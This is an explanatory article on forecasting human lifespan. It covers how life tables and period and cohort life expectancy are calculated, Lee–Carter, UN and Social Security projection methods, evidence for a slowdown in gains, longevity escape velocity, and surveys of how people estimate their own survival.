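# Forecasting human lifespan under possible radical technological change

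## What a life expectancy figure says and what it assumes

Life expectancy is the average number of years people of a given age have left to live. Statistical offices publish it, governments use it to set pension ages, and insurers use similar figures to price annuities. Every such figure depends on an assumption about future death rates, usually that they will stay the same or keep falling slowly.

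Forecasting human lifespan under possible radical technological change means estimating life expectancy without that assumption. Medicine might learn to slow or reverse ageing itself and so add decades or more to a life, a prospect called radical life extension. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might bring this about within the lifetimes of people now alive. Some researchers think it might also kill nearly everyone. Today's figure for a thirty-year-old would be far too low in the first case and far too high in the second. Demographers, gerontologists, forecasters and philosophers have all worked on the problem. They agree on little, but they mostly start from the same few calculations.

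### From yearly hazards to an average

Statisticians calculate life expectancy from a life table. For each age, the table lists the hazard, which is the probability that a person who reaches that age will die within the next year. To get an average lifespan, statisticians apply these hazards year by year to an imaginary group of newborns, usually 100,000.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose that 1,000 short-lived animals face a hazard of 10% in the first year of life, 20% in the second, 50% in the third and 100% in the fourth. In the first year 100 die, leaving 900. In the second 180 die, leaving 720. Half of those die in the third year, and the last 360 die in the fourth. If deaths fall on average in the middle of a year, the animals live a combined 950 years in the first year, 810 in the second, 540 in the third and 180 in the fourth. The total is 2,480 years, which divided by 1,000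 animals gives a life expectancy at birth of 2.48 years.

A human life table works the same way but has more rows. In the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* for 2023, which covers the United States, 50,785 of 100,000 men reach the age of 80. Their hazard is about 5.6%, so about 2,800 die within the year and 47,960 reach 81. Adding up all the years lived and dividing by 100,000 gives a life expectancy at birth of 75.8 years for men. The same calculation gives 81.1 for women. A man who has already reached 80 lives another 8.5 years on average, to 88.5, because this average excludes men who died younger.

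These averages are all means. The median age at death is the age by which half the group has died, and the mode is the age at which the largest number die. For American men in the 2023 table, the mean is about 76, the median about 80 and the mode 87 (the last two are calculated from the table's column of survivors). The three differ because early deaths are not balanced by equally late ones. A man who dies at 20 dies more than fifty years below the mean, and nobody lives that far beyond it.

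The gap between life expectancy and the most common age at death was far wider in the past. In a 2022 article on average lifespans, the UK's Office for National Statistics put male life expectancy at birth in England and Wales in 1841 at 40.2 years. The most common age at death that year, among those who lived past the age of ten, was 75.6. Deaths in childhood account for almost all of the difference, and because the average combined them with deaths in old age, it was a poor guide to when any particular person would die.

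The same problem occurs in reverse when very long lives are possible. Suppose a person has a 95% chance of dying at 85 and a 5% chance of living to 1,000. The median is still 85, but the mean is about 131 years, an age at which the person has no chance of dying. A forecast that gives only one of these numbers can mislead badly, and people who quote different ones can seem to disagree when they do not.

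### Period and cohort life expectancy

A life table needs a death rate for every age. Period life expectancy uses the rates recorded in one year (or a few years together) and assumes that they apply throughout a person's life. Cohort life expectancy is the average lifespan of people born in a given year, based on the death rates at each age in the year they reach it. For people born in 2000, for example, the rate at age 50 is the 2050 rate. Calculating cohort life expectancy for people now alive therefore requires a forecast of future death rates.

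The ONS life tables of May 2026 give both period and cohort life expectancy for babies born in the UK in 2024. The period figures are 83.3 years for girls and 79.4 for boys. The cohort figures are about seven years higher, at 90.2 and 86.9. The ONS illustrates the difference with imaginary twins, Chloe and Jack, who turn 26 in 2026. Chloe's period figure combines the 2026 death rate at age 26 with the 2026 rates at 27 and every later age, and comes to 58.0 further years. Her cohort figure uses the 2026 rate at 26, the 2027 rate at 27 and so on, and comes to 62.6. Jack's period and cohort figures are 54.3 and 59.2.

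Headlines usually report period life expectancy, although the ONS's *National life tables* (2025) warns that such figures are not true estimates of how long someone will live. Male period life expectancy in England and Wales fell by 1.2 years in 2020, during the pandemic, but the lower figure is right only for a boy who would face that year's death rates throughout his life. Slow, ordinary progress matters more in the long run. In *Period and cohort life expectancy explained* (2023), the ONS found a gap of around 8 to 10 years between the period and cohort measures for people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000. As a prediction, the 1950 period figure would have been wrong by most of a decade, even though there was no revolution in medicine.

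The cohort figure is therefore the better one for a person who wants to know how long they will live, but it depends on what the forecaster assumes. The ONS assumes that death rates up to the age of 90 will eventually fall by a steady 1.1% a year, and that the improvement shrinks to zero by 110. It calls the results "projections and not forecasts", meaning that they show what follows if the assumptions hold. Its low and high variants assume falls of 0.5% and 1.9% a year, and give a girl born in 2024 a life expectancy of 87.1 and 94.0 years respectively, a difference of less than seven years. The United Nations also extends past trends, taking the mean of thousands of simulated paths, according to Our World in Data's *Life expectancy at birth, projections* (2024).

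### Why curing one disease adds so little

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz showed that an adult's hazard of death rises by a constant proportion with each year of age. *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* (Gavrilov and Gavrilova, 2019) gives the modern rule of thumb as a doubling about every eight years. The American table fits this rule. A man's hazard rises from 0.5% at 50 to 16% at 90, a factor of 31, or almost five doublings in forty years.

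The hazard at age x is h(x) = a·e^(bx), where a sets the overall level and b sets how fast the hazard rises with age. The doubling time is ln(2)/b, or about 0.69/b. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* gives b as about 0.085 per year for American men in the 2010s, so their hazard doubles in a little over eight years.

The fit is poor before middle age, when accidents kill many young men, and disputed at the oldest ages. Several studies found that the hazard levels off after about 105, which would mean that there is no fixed age beyond which survival is impossible. Gavrilov and Gavrilova doubt this. They checked 930 American records of people born in 1900 against censuses and certificates, and could not confirm the age in 35% of the cases at 109 and over. When they removed the doubtful cases, the hazard kept rising with age. Too few people live that long for this to affect an average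 today, but it matters for maximum lifespan, the age that the longest-lived person reaches.

Because the hazard of death doubles about every eight years of age, a cure that halved it at every age would give an 80-year-old the hazard that a 72-year-old has now. Half of all deaths in any given year would disappear, but people would gain only a little under eight years of life. Removing a disease responsible for a quarter of deaths at every age would shift the whole schedule of hazards by about three years.

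Estimates from real data are close to this. In *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, the demographer S. Jay Olshansky reports his and his colleagues' estimates that curing cancer would add about three years to life expectancy and curing heart disease about four and a half. Curing the major fatal diseases together would bring life expectancy at birth to about 90. *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases* gives a lower figure for cardiovascular disease, 2.87 years. The gain is small because the people saved are old and likely to die soon afterwards of diabetes, cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

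Slowing ageing lowers b, the rate at which the hazard rises with age, and it adds many years only if the slowing is large. Suppose that from the age of 30 a man's hazard rose at half its present speed, so that at 50 he had the hazard of a 40-year-old and at 90 that of a 60-year-old. In the American table, this would raise the average age at death for men who reach 30 from 77.5 to about 109. No known treatment does anything like this in people. UIC Today's *Research to delay aging better investment than cancer, heart disease* describes a simulation in which a slight delay of ageing gave the average 51-year-old two more years, compared with one from major advances in treating cancer or heart disease.

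### If the hazard stopped rising

In the extreme case, a person's hazard stays at the same value h every year, so the chance of surviving n years is (1 − h)^n. Adding up those chances over all n gives the mean remaining life, which is very nearly 1/h for a small h. The median is the n at which the chance falls to one half, about 0.69/h. With a hazard of 1% a year, the mean is 100 years and the median is 69.

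A 20-year-old American man has a 0.1235% risk of dying within a year. If that annual risk never changed, his mean remaining life would be about 810 years and his median about 560, and one man in ten would live more than another 1,860 years. The most likely year of death would be the next one, because more of these men would be alive then than in any later year. The mean would be highest, followed by the median and then the mode, which is the reverse of today's order. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure of about 1,400 years, discussed later, comes from the same kind of calculation.

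These numbers are very sensitive to the hazard, h. A 20-year-old woman's hazard is a little over a third of the man's, and if she kept it for life, the mean would be nearly 2,270 years. Under present conditions, the difference between two such small hazards hardly affects life expectancy, because almost everybody survives their twenties. Without ageing, it changes the mean by more than a thousand years. The formula is sound, but nobody knows what h to use, and a forecaster who uses today's value has to assume that accidents, violence and infection will stay at their present rates for centuries.

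### Longevity escape velocity

With each year that passes, a person loses about a year of remaining life expectancy, and medical progress restores some of it. Longevity escape velocity, a threshold between slow progress and a frozen hazard, is reached when progress restores at least the whole year, so that remaining life expectancy, measured at a fixed age, rises by one year or more per calendar year. The table follows someone who starts with a remaining life expectancy of 20 years while medical progress speeds up.

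| Year | Years left at start | Used up by living | Added by medicine | Years left at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 19.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 18.9 |

In the first two years the person's remaining life expectancy still falls, though more slowly in the second. In the third it grows, and if medicine kept up that pace it would never run out. The table slightly overstates the yearly loss, because surviving a year raises a person's expected age at death. Between 60 and 61, for example, an American man's remaining expectancy falls by three quarters of a year. Escape velocity also doesn't guarantee anyone's survival, since a person whose expectancy is growing can still die next week.

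In *Escape Velocity*, the biogerontologist Aubrey de Grey (2004) put the condition in terms of hazards. He reasoned that the hazard rises by about 10% with each year of age at the ages when most people die, so death rates at every age would have to fall by about 10% each calendar year to cancel the rise. A person's hazard would then stay constant as they aged, as in the earlier case, and any faster fall would lengthen their remaining life expectancy.

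The ONS assumes death rates will fall by 1.1% a year, or 1.9% in its high variant. Its method assumes the future will resemble the past, so it doesn't allow for a year in which the rate of decline jumps to 10%, about nine times the main assumption, or one in which most of the population dies. The published life expectancy of 90.2 years for a girl born in 2024 therefore leaves out both possibilities, though her parents probably want a forecast that includes them.

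## Official projections that extend past trends

National statistical offices, pension agencies and the United Nations all extend past trends in mortality, with some adjustments. Demographers disagree about which trend to extend, and the choice can change the projected lifespan of a young woman today by more than ten years.

### The Lee–Carter model

In 1992 Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published a model of American mortality that demographers still use widely. It has one main equation:

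ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) · k(t)

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and a(x) is the average of its logarithm over the years of data. The index k(t) tracks overall mortality and falls as death rates fall. b(x) is how sensitive the death rate at age x is to changes in the index, which varies by age. The equation uses logarithms because death rates tend to fall by a steady percentage rather than a steady amount.

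Forecasters fit all three terms to past data, then hold a(x) and b(x) fixed and project only the index. They usually treat the index as a random walk with drift, in which each year's value equals the previous year's plus a fixed step (the drift) and a random shock. Suppose the index falls by 1 a year on average, and b is 0.01 at age 70 and 0.03 at age 5. The death rate then falls by about 1% a year at age 70 and 3% a year at age 5. If 3% of 70-year-olds die each year now, about 2.2% will in thirty years.

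The random shocks determine the margin of error. If their standard deviation is 1.5 in this example, there is a 95% chance that the index will fall by between 29 and 71 over fifty years. The death rate at 70 would then be between 49% and 75% of its present level. Since an adult's death rate doubles about every eight years of age, a 70-year-old fifty years from now would have the death rate of someone three to eight years younger today. Life expectancy would rise by roughly the same amount, so its 95% range is only about five years wide.

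In this model, a new kind of medicine would have to appear as an enormous shock, a steeper drift or a change in b(x), and forecasters estimate all of these from past data. With the numbers above, a 10% fall in the death rate at 70 in a single year would require a shock more than six standard deviations from the average, which has a probability of about one in ten billion. Longevity escape velocity would require such falls year after year.

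Past trends are also a poor guide because a treatment that slowed ageing would help the old most, whereas past progress helped the young most. According to the Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026), the annual report on the American public pension programme, death rates fell by 2.83% a year for children under 15 between 1900 and 2024, but by only 0.77% for people aged 65 and over. A forecaster who assumes the same age pattern will project the fastest progress at ages when very few people now die.

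The result also depends on the choice of years. The usual estimate of the drift is the change in the index between the first and last years of data, divided by the number of years between them. The Social Security Administration's *The Long-Range Demographic Assumptions for the 2026 Trustees Report* (2026) says that Lee and Carter long recommended starting in 1900, but in 2015 they suggested 1950, which gives somewhat faster improvement for people over 65. The last year matters just as much. American life expectancy fell from 78.7 years in 2019 to 76.3 in 2021, so a series that ended in 2021 would have given a much smaller drift.

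### The United Nations method

The UN's demographers start from life expectancy rather than from death rates. They model how much a country's life expectancy rises in a given period, depending on the level it has already reached. Gains are usually slow where life expectancy is very low, fastest at intermediate levels, and slow again where it is already high.

Each country has its own version of this curve. The demographers estimate it with a Bayesian method that starts with the pattern across all countries and adjusts it to fit the country's own record, so a country with little data ends up close to the general pattern. A computer then draws thousands of plausible curves and projects each one forward with random variation. The spread of these projections shows the uncertainty around the published mean. Finally, the demographers convert life expectancy into death rates by age.

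The curves describe gains that countries have made. Under the model, it is practically impossible for life expectancy to rise by a year every year for decades, or for most of the world's population to die. According to Our World in Data, the UN left out the years 2020 to 2023 when it fitted its model so that the pandemic would not distort the long-run trend. The Social Security actuaries leave out the same years. The recovery of American life expectancy to 78.9 years by 2024 supports this decision so far. But leaving out those years also removes the most recent worldwide jump in deaths from the data forecasters use to judge what may happen.

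In early September 2026, the United Nations still presented *World Population Prospects 2024*, its twenty-eighth set of estimates and projections, as its flagship report. *All countries*, a table compiled from that edition by the French demographic institute INED, lists life expectancy as 73.8 years worldwide, 64.4 in Africa and 80.1 in Northern America.

### Social Security's forecast by cause of death

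The American actuaries think extrapolation alone is too crude. They divide deaths into six groups: cardiovascular disease, cancer, violence and accidents, respiratory disease, dementia, and everything else. For each group, they estimate the recent trend in death rates by age and sex, then move it towards a long-run rate of decline that applies from 2050.

The programme's trustees set the long-run rates by judgment. Death rates from cardiovascular disease, for example, fell by about 2.1% a year between 1979 and 2024, but more slowly in the last ten years. The trustees generally assume a rate between the longer-term and recent ones. For dementia they assume modest progress, although the government researchers the actuaries consulted were pessimistic about a breakthrough.

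A method based on judgment could allow for medicine that slows ageing. The Social Security Administration's actuaries considered this possibility and left it out. They reason that a longer maximum lifespan would require a fundamental change in the ageing process, and they see "no clear evidence that it will be achieved" within the 75-year projection period. They contrast mortality with worker productivity, for which they see no apparent technological limit.

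Leaving out a possible breakthrough is defensible for a central estimate, because a 10% chance of one would barely move the median. But it could move the mean a great deal, and life expectancy is a mean. The lack of clear evidence is a good reason to give a breakthrough a low probability, not the zero probability that the projection in effect assumes.

Forecasts based on asking specialists about one disease at a time also leave out breakthroughs. In a 2016 Johns Hopkins study, medical researchers and clinicians estimated how fast death rates would fall up to 2040. They expected deaths from cardiovascular disease among people aged 85 and over to fall by 0.5% to 0.6% a year, while the trustees assume 1.5% in the long run. Slower ageing would reduce deaths from most diseases at once, but a cardiologist asked about heart disease has no particular reason to consider it.

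The trustees publish three scenarios, named for their cost to the pension programme. In the low-cost scenario, people die sooner and so collect less in pensions. The table gives the annual fall in age- and sex-adjusted death rates between 2025 and 2100 in each scenario. The life expectancies marked "about" are rough estimates from the eight-year doubling rule.

| Scenario | Annual fall in death rates | Total fall by 2100 | Period life expectancy in 2100 |
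|---|---|---|---|
| Low-cost | 0.25% | 17% | about 81 |
| Intermediate | 0.73% | 42% | 85.3 |
| High-cost | 1.28% | 62% | about 90 |

The intermediate figure comes from *Unisex Life Expectancy at Birth and Age 65* (Bye, Morgan and Morris, 2026), which starts from 79.0 years in 2025 and projects an increase of 6.3 years. The rule of thumb gives the same increase. On a cohort basis, Bye and colleagues project a life expectancy of 84.3 years for Americans born in 2026 and 89.1 for those born in 2100.

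Other American agencies' projections are close to the trustees'. The trustees project a period life expectancy of 81.7 years in 2056, the Congressional Budget Office 82.3 and the Census Bureau 83.8. Lee's own 2016 projections implied about the same long-run finances for the programme as the trustees' 2015 figures. Small differences still matter to a pension fund. In *Social Security's Financial Outlook*, the economist Munnell (2026) called the latest report's mortality assumptions unpersuasive. All the mortality changes in that report together improved the programme's long-run balance by only 0.09% of taxable payroll.

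Even in the Social Security Trustees' low-cost scenario, death rates keep falling for 75 years. The trustees do not claim that their three scenarios cover every possible outcome. They also run 5,000 simulations of the programme's finances in which mortality, births, wages and other quantities vary at random, and they warn that such modelling "reflects only what occurred in the historical period". They add that many experts expect larger shifts, so the true range of uncertainty may be wider than the simulated one.

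### Ceilings that people outlived

In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not rise above 64.75 years. He took the lowest death rate he thought attainable at each age and worked out the resulting average lifespan. He assumed there would be no radical innovations, since he saw no reason to expect any. Women in New Zealand had already passed his limit when he published. American life expectancy for both sexes combined first passed it in 1942, at 64.9 years.

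Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel collected many proposed limits to life expectancy in *Broken Limits to Life Expectancy* (2002). In 1990, for example, Olshansky and colleagues held that people aged 50 would not live more than another 35 years on average unless medicine could control ageing itself. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996.

Oeppen and Vaupel also plotted the highest national life expectancy for women in each year. This record had risen almost linearly since 1840, by about 2.5 years a decade. *Ethics of a long life* gives the same pace for the countries that did best since 1850, about three months a year.

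The limits failed because the people who set them underestimated what medicine and public health could still do. *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity* gives an example from the 1960s, when rich countries had almost eliminated deaths from communicable diseases and many experts believed that little further progress was possible. Large reductions in deaths from heart disease and stroke followed. In the United States, men's death rates rose by 0.5% a year from 1954 to 1968 and then fell by 1.8% a year until 1982. A forecast based only on the trend in the earlier period would have predicted ever shorter lives for men.

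This record is good evidence against fixed ceilings, but it doesn't show that life expectancy will keep rising in a straight line. The Social Security Administration's actuaries point out that even if death rates at each age kept falling at their past pace, gains in life expectancy would slow. This is because fewer deaths among the young are left to prevent. Halving an infant death rate of 10% saves five babies in every hundred, most of whom go on to live for decades, while halving a rate of 0.5% saves only one in four hundred.

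Once few people die young, further gains in life expectancy have to come from lower death rates among older adults. Under the eight-year doubling rule, a 1% fall in adult death rates adds about 0.12 years to life expectancy. To keep gaining 2.5 years a decade, a country would need its adult death rates to fall by about 2.1% a year. American death rates for all ages combined fell about that fast between 1936 and 1954, helped by antibiotics, but they have fallen by an average of 1% a year since 1900.

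"Extending the past trend" can mean extending either the rise in life expectancy or the fall in death rates. For life expectancy to keep rising in a straight line, progress against the diseases of old age must speed up, whereas a steady percentage fall in death rates, as in the Lee–Carter model, makes life expectancy rise more and more slowly. The actuaries also object to using the record line for any particular country. They cite later work by Lee and by Jacques Vallin and France Meslé that found the line has been flattening, and note that gaps between rich countries have persisted.

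### Evidence of a slowdown

Olshansky and colleagues returned to the question in *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), using death rates from 1990 to 2019 in eight countries with very long-lived populations, and in Hong Kong and the United States. They asked whether life expectancy was still rising by about three years a decade, which they defined as radical life extension. That is roughly the twentieth-century pace, and much less than an end to ageing would bring.

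They found that gains had slowed overall. They expect at most 15% of women and 5% of men to reach 100, according to *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*, a summary in the German sports medicine journal sportärztezeitung. The biologist William Mair notes in the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits—for now* (2024) that maximum lifespan did not change over the period.

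Olshansky thinks this slowdown confirms a forecast. He told TIME (2024) that in 1990 his group had predicted slower gains early in the new century, "as the ability to manufacture time begins to wane". That forecast has held up better than the limit on life expectancy the group proposed the same year.

Other data point to a slowdown. Cardona and Bishai (2018), in *The slowing pace of life expectancy gains since 1950*, compared 139 countries. In the healthiest group, where life expectancy was already 71 or more, the gain per decade fell from 4.80 years in the 1950s to 2.39 in the 2000s. The later figure almost matches the pace of Oeppen and Vaupel's line, so it alone would not refute them. The past decade and a half is harder to reconcile with their line. *Understanding changes to life expectancy and inequalities* dates a marked slowdown in many rich countries to around 2012, well before the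 pandemic.

Optimists reply that the slowdown is uneven. Life expectancy is still rising in the leading regions, such as Switzerland and parts of northern Italy and Spain, and a new advance against cancer or dementia could restore the earlier pace, according to *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*. *Ethics of a long life* reports that some researchers expect half of Europeans born now to reach 100. That is several times the share that Olshansky and colleagues think likely.

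Advocates of anti-ageing research reply differently. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century Still Seems Foolish* concedes that the old approach to the diseases of old age has produced marginal results. It is optimistic because scientists have now begun to treat ageing itself, which it argues makes those results a poor guide to future progress. However, none of the new therapies is in wide use among patients, and nobody knows how well they will work.

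Olshansky and colleagues could accept most of this. They conclude that radical life extension is implausible in this century unless medicine can markedly slow the biological processes of ageing. Their data, which end in 2019, show what happens without such medicine but provide little evidence about how likely it is to be developed.

### People born between 1939 and 2000

Period life expectancy can rise more slowly even while the average lifespan of successive birth cohorts keeps growing at the old pace. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) therefore studied cohorts in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*. They used six methods, including Lee–Carter and the UN's 2024 projections, to forecast the remaining lifetime death rates of people born between 1939 and 2000 in 23 rich countries with low mortality.

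Among women born between 1900 and 1938, cohort life expectancy in the leading country rose by 0.46 years per birth year. If that had continued, women born in 1980 would live to 100 on average, and those born in 2000 to about 109. All six methods projected slower gains, from 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year, and none projected a life expectancy of 100 for any cohort. The UN's projections implied a gain of 0.23 years. For the median country, the pace fell from 0.48 years to between 0.20 and 0.27.

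These forecasts are still more optimistic than those of Olshansky and colleagues. The published slopes and gaps imply an average lifespan of very roughly 93 to 97 years for women born in 2000 in the leading country. At that average, well over 15% of them would reach 100.

Because forecasts of this kind have been too low before, Andrade and colleagues tested five of the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, whose lifespans they could compare with the forecasts. The Lee–Carter forecasts for the leading country were too low by 2.37 years on average. For the first twenty of the newer cohorts, the same method forecast lifespans 3.01 years below the straight line, so an error as large as the one in the test could account for 79% of the apparent slowdown. A newer method, which smooths death rates across ages and years, was off by only 0.36 years in the test, and its forecasts still fell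 2.75 years below the line.

Andrade and colleagues conclude that bias alone is unlikely to explain the slowdown. Results from the newer method support this conclusion well, but those from Lee–Carter support it much less. One of the other methods had an error of 0.86 years for the median country, larger than the 0.79-year gap it was meant to explain, and its estimates were very imprecise.

The breakdown by age is stronger evidence because much of it needs no forecast. In Switzerland, smaller gains among children under five account for 54% of the slowdown, and smaller gains among everyone under twenty account for 70%. Everyone in the study had already reached twenty, so the researchers had observed these death rates. Earlier generations gained years mainly because fewer children died, and later improvements cannot repeat that gain.

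Andrade and colleagues also asked what would happen if death rates fell twice as fast as they forecast. In that scenario, Swiss life expectancy rose by an average of 0.32 years per year of birth instead of 0.20, still well below the 0.52 for people born between 1900 and 1938. They infer that even substantial new progress is unlikely to reverse the slowdown for people now alive.

That holds for the doubling they tested, but their breakdown gives no reason to think that progress in old age is running out. People over sixty account for only 5% of the Swiss slowdown. When the researchers doubled the rate of improvement, that age group's contribution more than doubled, from 0.09 years to 0.21, because most of the people studied have yet to grow old. Medicine that slowed ageing would act on ages over sixty. Andrade and colleagues write that treating the underlying causes of age-related mortality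 could significantly delay ageing, and they list medical breakthroughs and epidemics among the events that could upset their forecast.

The optimists' straight-line forecast depends on similar conditions. The line already includes the effects of vaccines, antibiotics and heart drugs, so anyone who extends it assumes that advances on that scale will continue and that no catastrophe will break the trend. For a woman born in 2000, the straight-line forecast and the slower ones differ by more than ten years, and neither side's figures include a medicine that stops ageing or a disaster that kills most people.

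## How lay people estimate their own lifespan

People estimating their own lifespan can allow for both a cure for ageing and a catastrophe, because no statistical model ties them to past death rates. Their answers are still close to today's life expectancy. In Ipsos' *Attitudes to Ageing 2025* (2025), the average age people expected to reach was 78. *I'm Going to Live How Long?* (Cerino, Felts and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,184 people aged 20 to 79, whose average answer was 79.84. American life expectancy at birth was about 79 in 2024, and people who have reached middle age should expect to live longer than that.

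Economists prefer to ask for probabilities because an expected age doesn't show how sure people are, or whether they see any chance of a very short or very long life.

### The Health and Retirement Study question

The American Health and Retirement Study began in 1992 with people in their fifties and early sixties, and its interviewers return every two years. In the first round, they asked people to rate their chances of living to 75 or more, and then to 85 or more, from 0 ("absolutely no chance") to 10 ("absolutely certain"). In 1994 they changed the scale to 0 to 100 so that people could answer in percentages.

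Researchers can compare the average answer with a life table for people of the same age and sex, or follow the respondents and see who dies. Hurd and McGarry (2002) did both in *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Probabilities of Survival*. The table shows the average answers that people born between 1931 and 1941 gave in 1992, next to figures from the 1990 life table.

| | Average answer | Life table |
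|---|---|---|
| Women living to 75 | 66% | 75% |
| Women living to 85 | 46% | 44% |
| Men living to 75 | 62% | 59% |
| Men living to 85 | 39% | 24% |

Most of the average estimates are close to the life table, but women were too pessimistic about reaching 75 and men were far too optimistic about reaching 85. Hurd and McGarry suggest that people judge by relatives and friends of both sexes and don't adjust enough for women living longer.

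The men also underestimated how steeply their risk of dying would rise with age. For a man of 56, roughly the middle of the group, their answers imply a risk of about 2.5% a year up to 75 and 4.6% a year in the ten years after that, a little less than double. In the life table, the risk more than triples, from 2.7% to 8.6% a year. *Subjective Survival Probabilities in the Health and Retirement Study* (2007) reports more generally that many respondents fail to allow for the rise in death rates with age.

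However, the 1990 table may be the wrong standard, because it is a period table and leaves out any later fall in death rates. If death rates at every age fell by 1% a year after 1990, a 56-year-old man's chance of reaching 85 would be about 31% instead of 24%. If they fell by 2% a year, it would be about 38%, almost exactly what the men said. In 1985 the economist Hamermesh found a similar pattern in another sample and suggested that people might be extrapolating past gains in longevity.

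The women's answers don't fit this explanation. If death rates fell by 1% a year, their chance of reaching 85 would be about 51%, five points more than they said. The 2007 study also found that successive generations nearing old age did not raise their answers as lifespans grew. People who extrapolated past gains would have raised them. The men's answers were probably more accurate than the 1990 table suggests, but perhaps by luck.

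### What people know about their own survival

Hurd and McGarry studied 11,090 people aged 46 to 65, of whom 183 died before the second interview. In 1992, those who later died put their chance of reaching 75 at 45% on average, compared with 65% for the survivors. Of those who died, 43% had put it at 40% or less, compared with about 11% of the survivors.

This is good evidence that the answers are informative, though the test covers only two years, and many of those who died must already have known they were ill. *The Predictive Validity of Subjective Survival Probabilities Among Older Adults With Pain* (Fennell, 2023) used a longer test, comparing the answers 7,075 people aged 57 to 89 gave in 2000 with the ages at which they died. People in pain were more likely than others to give themselves a low chance of survival and turn out to be right.

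Hurd and McGarry also looked at what made people change their answers between the two interviews. Those whose health went from good to poor lowered their estimated chance of reaching 75 by 16 percentage points on average. A new cancer diagnosis lowered it by 11 points. If a respondent's mother died before 75, the respondent's estimated chance of reaching 75 fell by 12 points and that of reaching 85 by 20. If she died between 75 and 85, only the estimate for reaching 85 fell significantly, by about 8 points.

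These revisions are sensible, since a mother's death at 80 is evidence that people in her family can live past 75. Other revisions are harder to defend. The death of a husband or wife lowered respondents' estimates of their chance of reaching 75 by 9 points, although spouses are not genetically related. The death of a brother or sister, who shares the respondent's genes, had no measurable effect. Bereavement can harm a widow's health, which could justify a lower estimate, but grief may also make people more pessimistic about their prospects.

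*Subjective life expectancy and actual mortality*, which followed more than 2,000 Dutch workers aged 50 to 64, found that people used their health and family history to estimate how long they would live. Those who were satisfied with life and confident in their own abilities also expected to live longer. *Social patterning of subjective life expectancy in late midlife* (Siren, 2025), based on a survey of 3,327 Finns, found that women, people in good health and people with high incomes expected to live longer.

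Many answers are round numbers. Asked their chance of reaching 75, about 10% of the American respondents said 50% in both 1992 and 1994, 9% said 100% both times and 2% said zero both times. The change of scale between the two surveys probably kept these shares down. Someone who says 50% may think the chances are even, or may have no idea. Nobody in their fifties is certain to reach 75, so 100% can only mean "very likely". If people round this coarsely, a survey will usually miss a belief in a 3% chance of living to 150.

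### Younger and older adults err in opposite directions

The Health and Retirement Study covers people over about 50. To learn what younger people think, *YOLO* (Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, 2019) surveyed nearly 5,000 Americans aged 28, 38, 48, 58, 68 or 78, ages chosen to avoid milestones such as 40. Respondents used a slider to estimate their chance of living at least one, two, five or ten more years.

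Younger people underestimated their chances of survival and older people overestimated them. In an early version of their paper, Heimer and colleagues put a 28-year-old man's chance of living another five years at 99.4%. Men of that age believed it was 92.8%, which implies a risk of dying twelve times as high. A 68-year-old with a 71.4% chance of living to 78 believed it was 82.4%.

*YOLO*'s explanation is that people give too much weight to the causes of death that come most easily to mind, which for the young are accidents, violence and disasters. Such causes account for only about a twentieth of deaths, but respondents gave them roughly half as much weight as illness or ageing. Respondents who were pessimistic about their own survival also gave higher estimates of how many Americans die in plane crashes, but not of how many are struck by lightning, which gets less news coverage.

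Young people may underestimate their survival by less than their stated probabilities suggest. According to Heimer and colleagues, the average 38-year-old man underestimated his chance of surviving one more year by more than ten percentage points. Someone who faced a 10% risk of death every year would live only about ten more years on average. Yet when the researchers asked respondents what age they expected to reach, the errors were much smaller. Women aged 28 expected to live to 84 on average, compared with 86 in the life table. Much of the error in the stated probabilities probably comes from the way people use percentages near 100.

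The direction of the error is more certain, because it was the same for both questions. The researchers gave half of the respondents the correct life table figures, but this made little difference to their answers.

### Saving and annuities

Economists study these beliefs because they affect how much people save. Heimer and colleagues compared a standard model of lifetime saving that used the survey answers with one that used life table probabilities. With the survey answers, young people in the model saved 26% less, and retired people drew down their savings 27% more slowly. This version also fitted data on actual spending better.

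The survey gives the model some support. People who expected to live longer saved more, as the model predicts, even after the researchers controlled for income and education. This is only a correlation, since it would be unethical to run an experiment that makes people expect to die sooner.

Pessimism about survival may also explain why few people buy annuities, which pay an income until death in return for a lump sum. Suppose an insurer charges $100,000 for $5,000 a year. Ignoring interest, the price is fair for someone with 20 years left. Someone who expects to live only 15 more years will think they would lose $25,000, and refuse the deal.

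O'Dea and Sturrock (2023), in *Survival Pessimism and the Demand for Annuities*, modelled a market in which insurers set prices using measured death rates and buyers misjudge their own chances of dying. *What matters for annuity demand* (2023) cites their work as showing that pessimism can greatly reduce purchases, but tests whether pessimism matters more than people's actual life expectancy. Morelli, in *Does pessimism really suppress annuity sales?*, reports that it does not; some people avoid annuities because they correctly expect a short life.

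Beliefs about radical technology would affect the same decisions. Someone who expects to live to 150 has good reason to save more and buy an annuity at today's price, provided the insurer stays solvent long enough to pay it. Expecting a catastrophe in 20 years is a reason to spend now.

### Possible, expected and wanted

Hurd (2009) concludes in *Subjective Probabilities in Household Surveys* that survey answers about survival have considerable predictive power when people have private information. A woman may know things about her own heart that no life table includes, but that knowledge won't help her judge whether scientists will learn to slow ageing. We have only opinion polls on that question, and they mix up whether people think much longer lives are possible, whether they expect to live that long themselves, and whether they want to.

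In the standard early poll, *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013), Pew Research Center asked 2,012 American adults about treatments that would slow ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. While 56% said they would not want the treatments themselves, 68% thought most other people would. Only 25% thought it likely that the average American would live to 120 by 2050, and 73% thought it unlikely.

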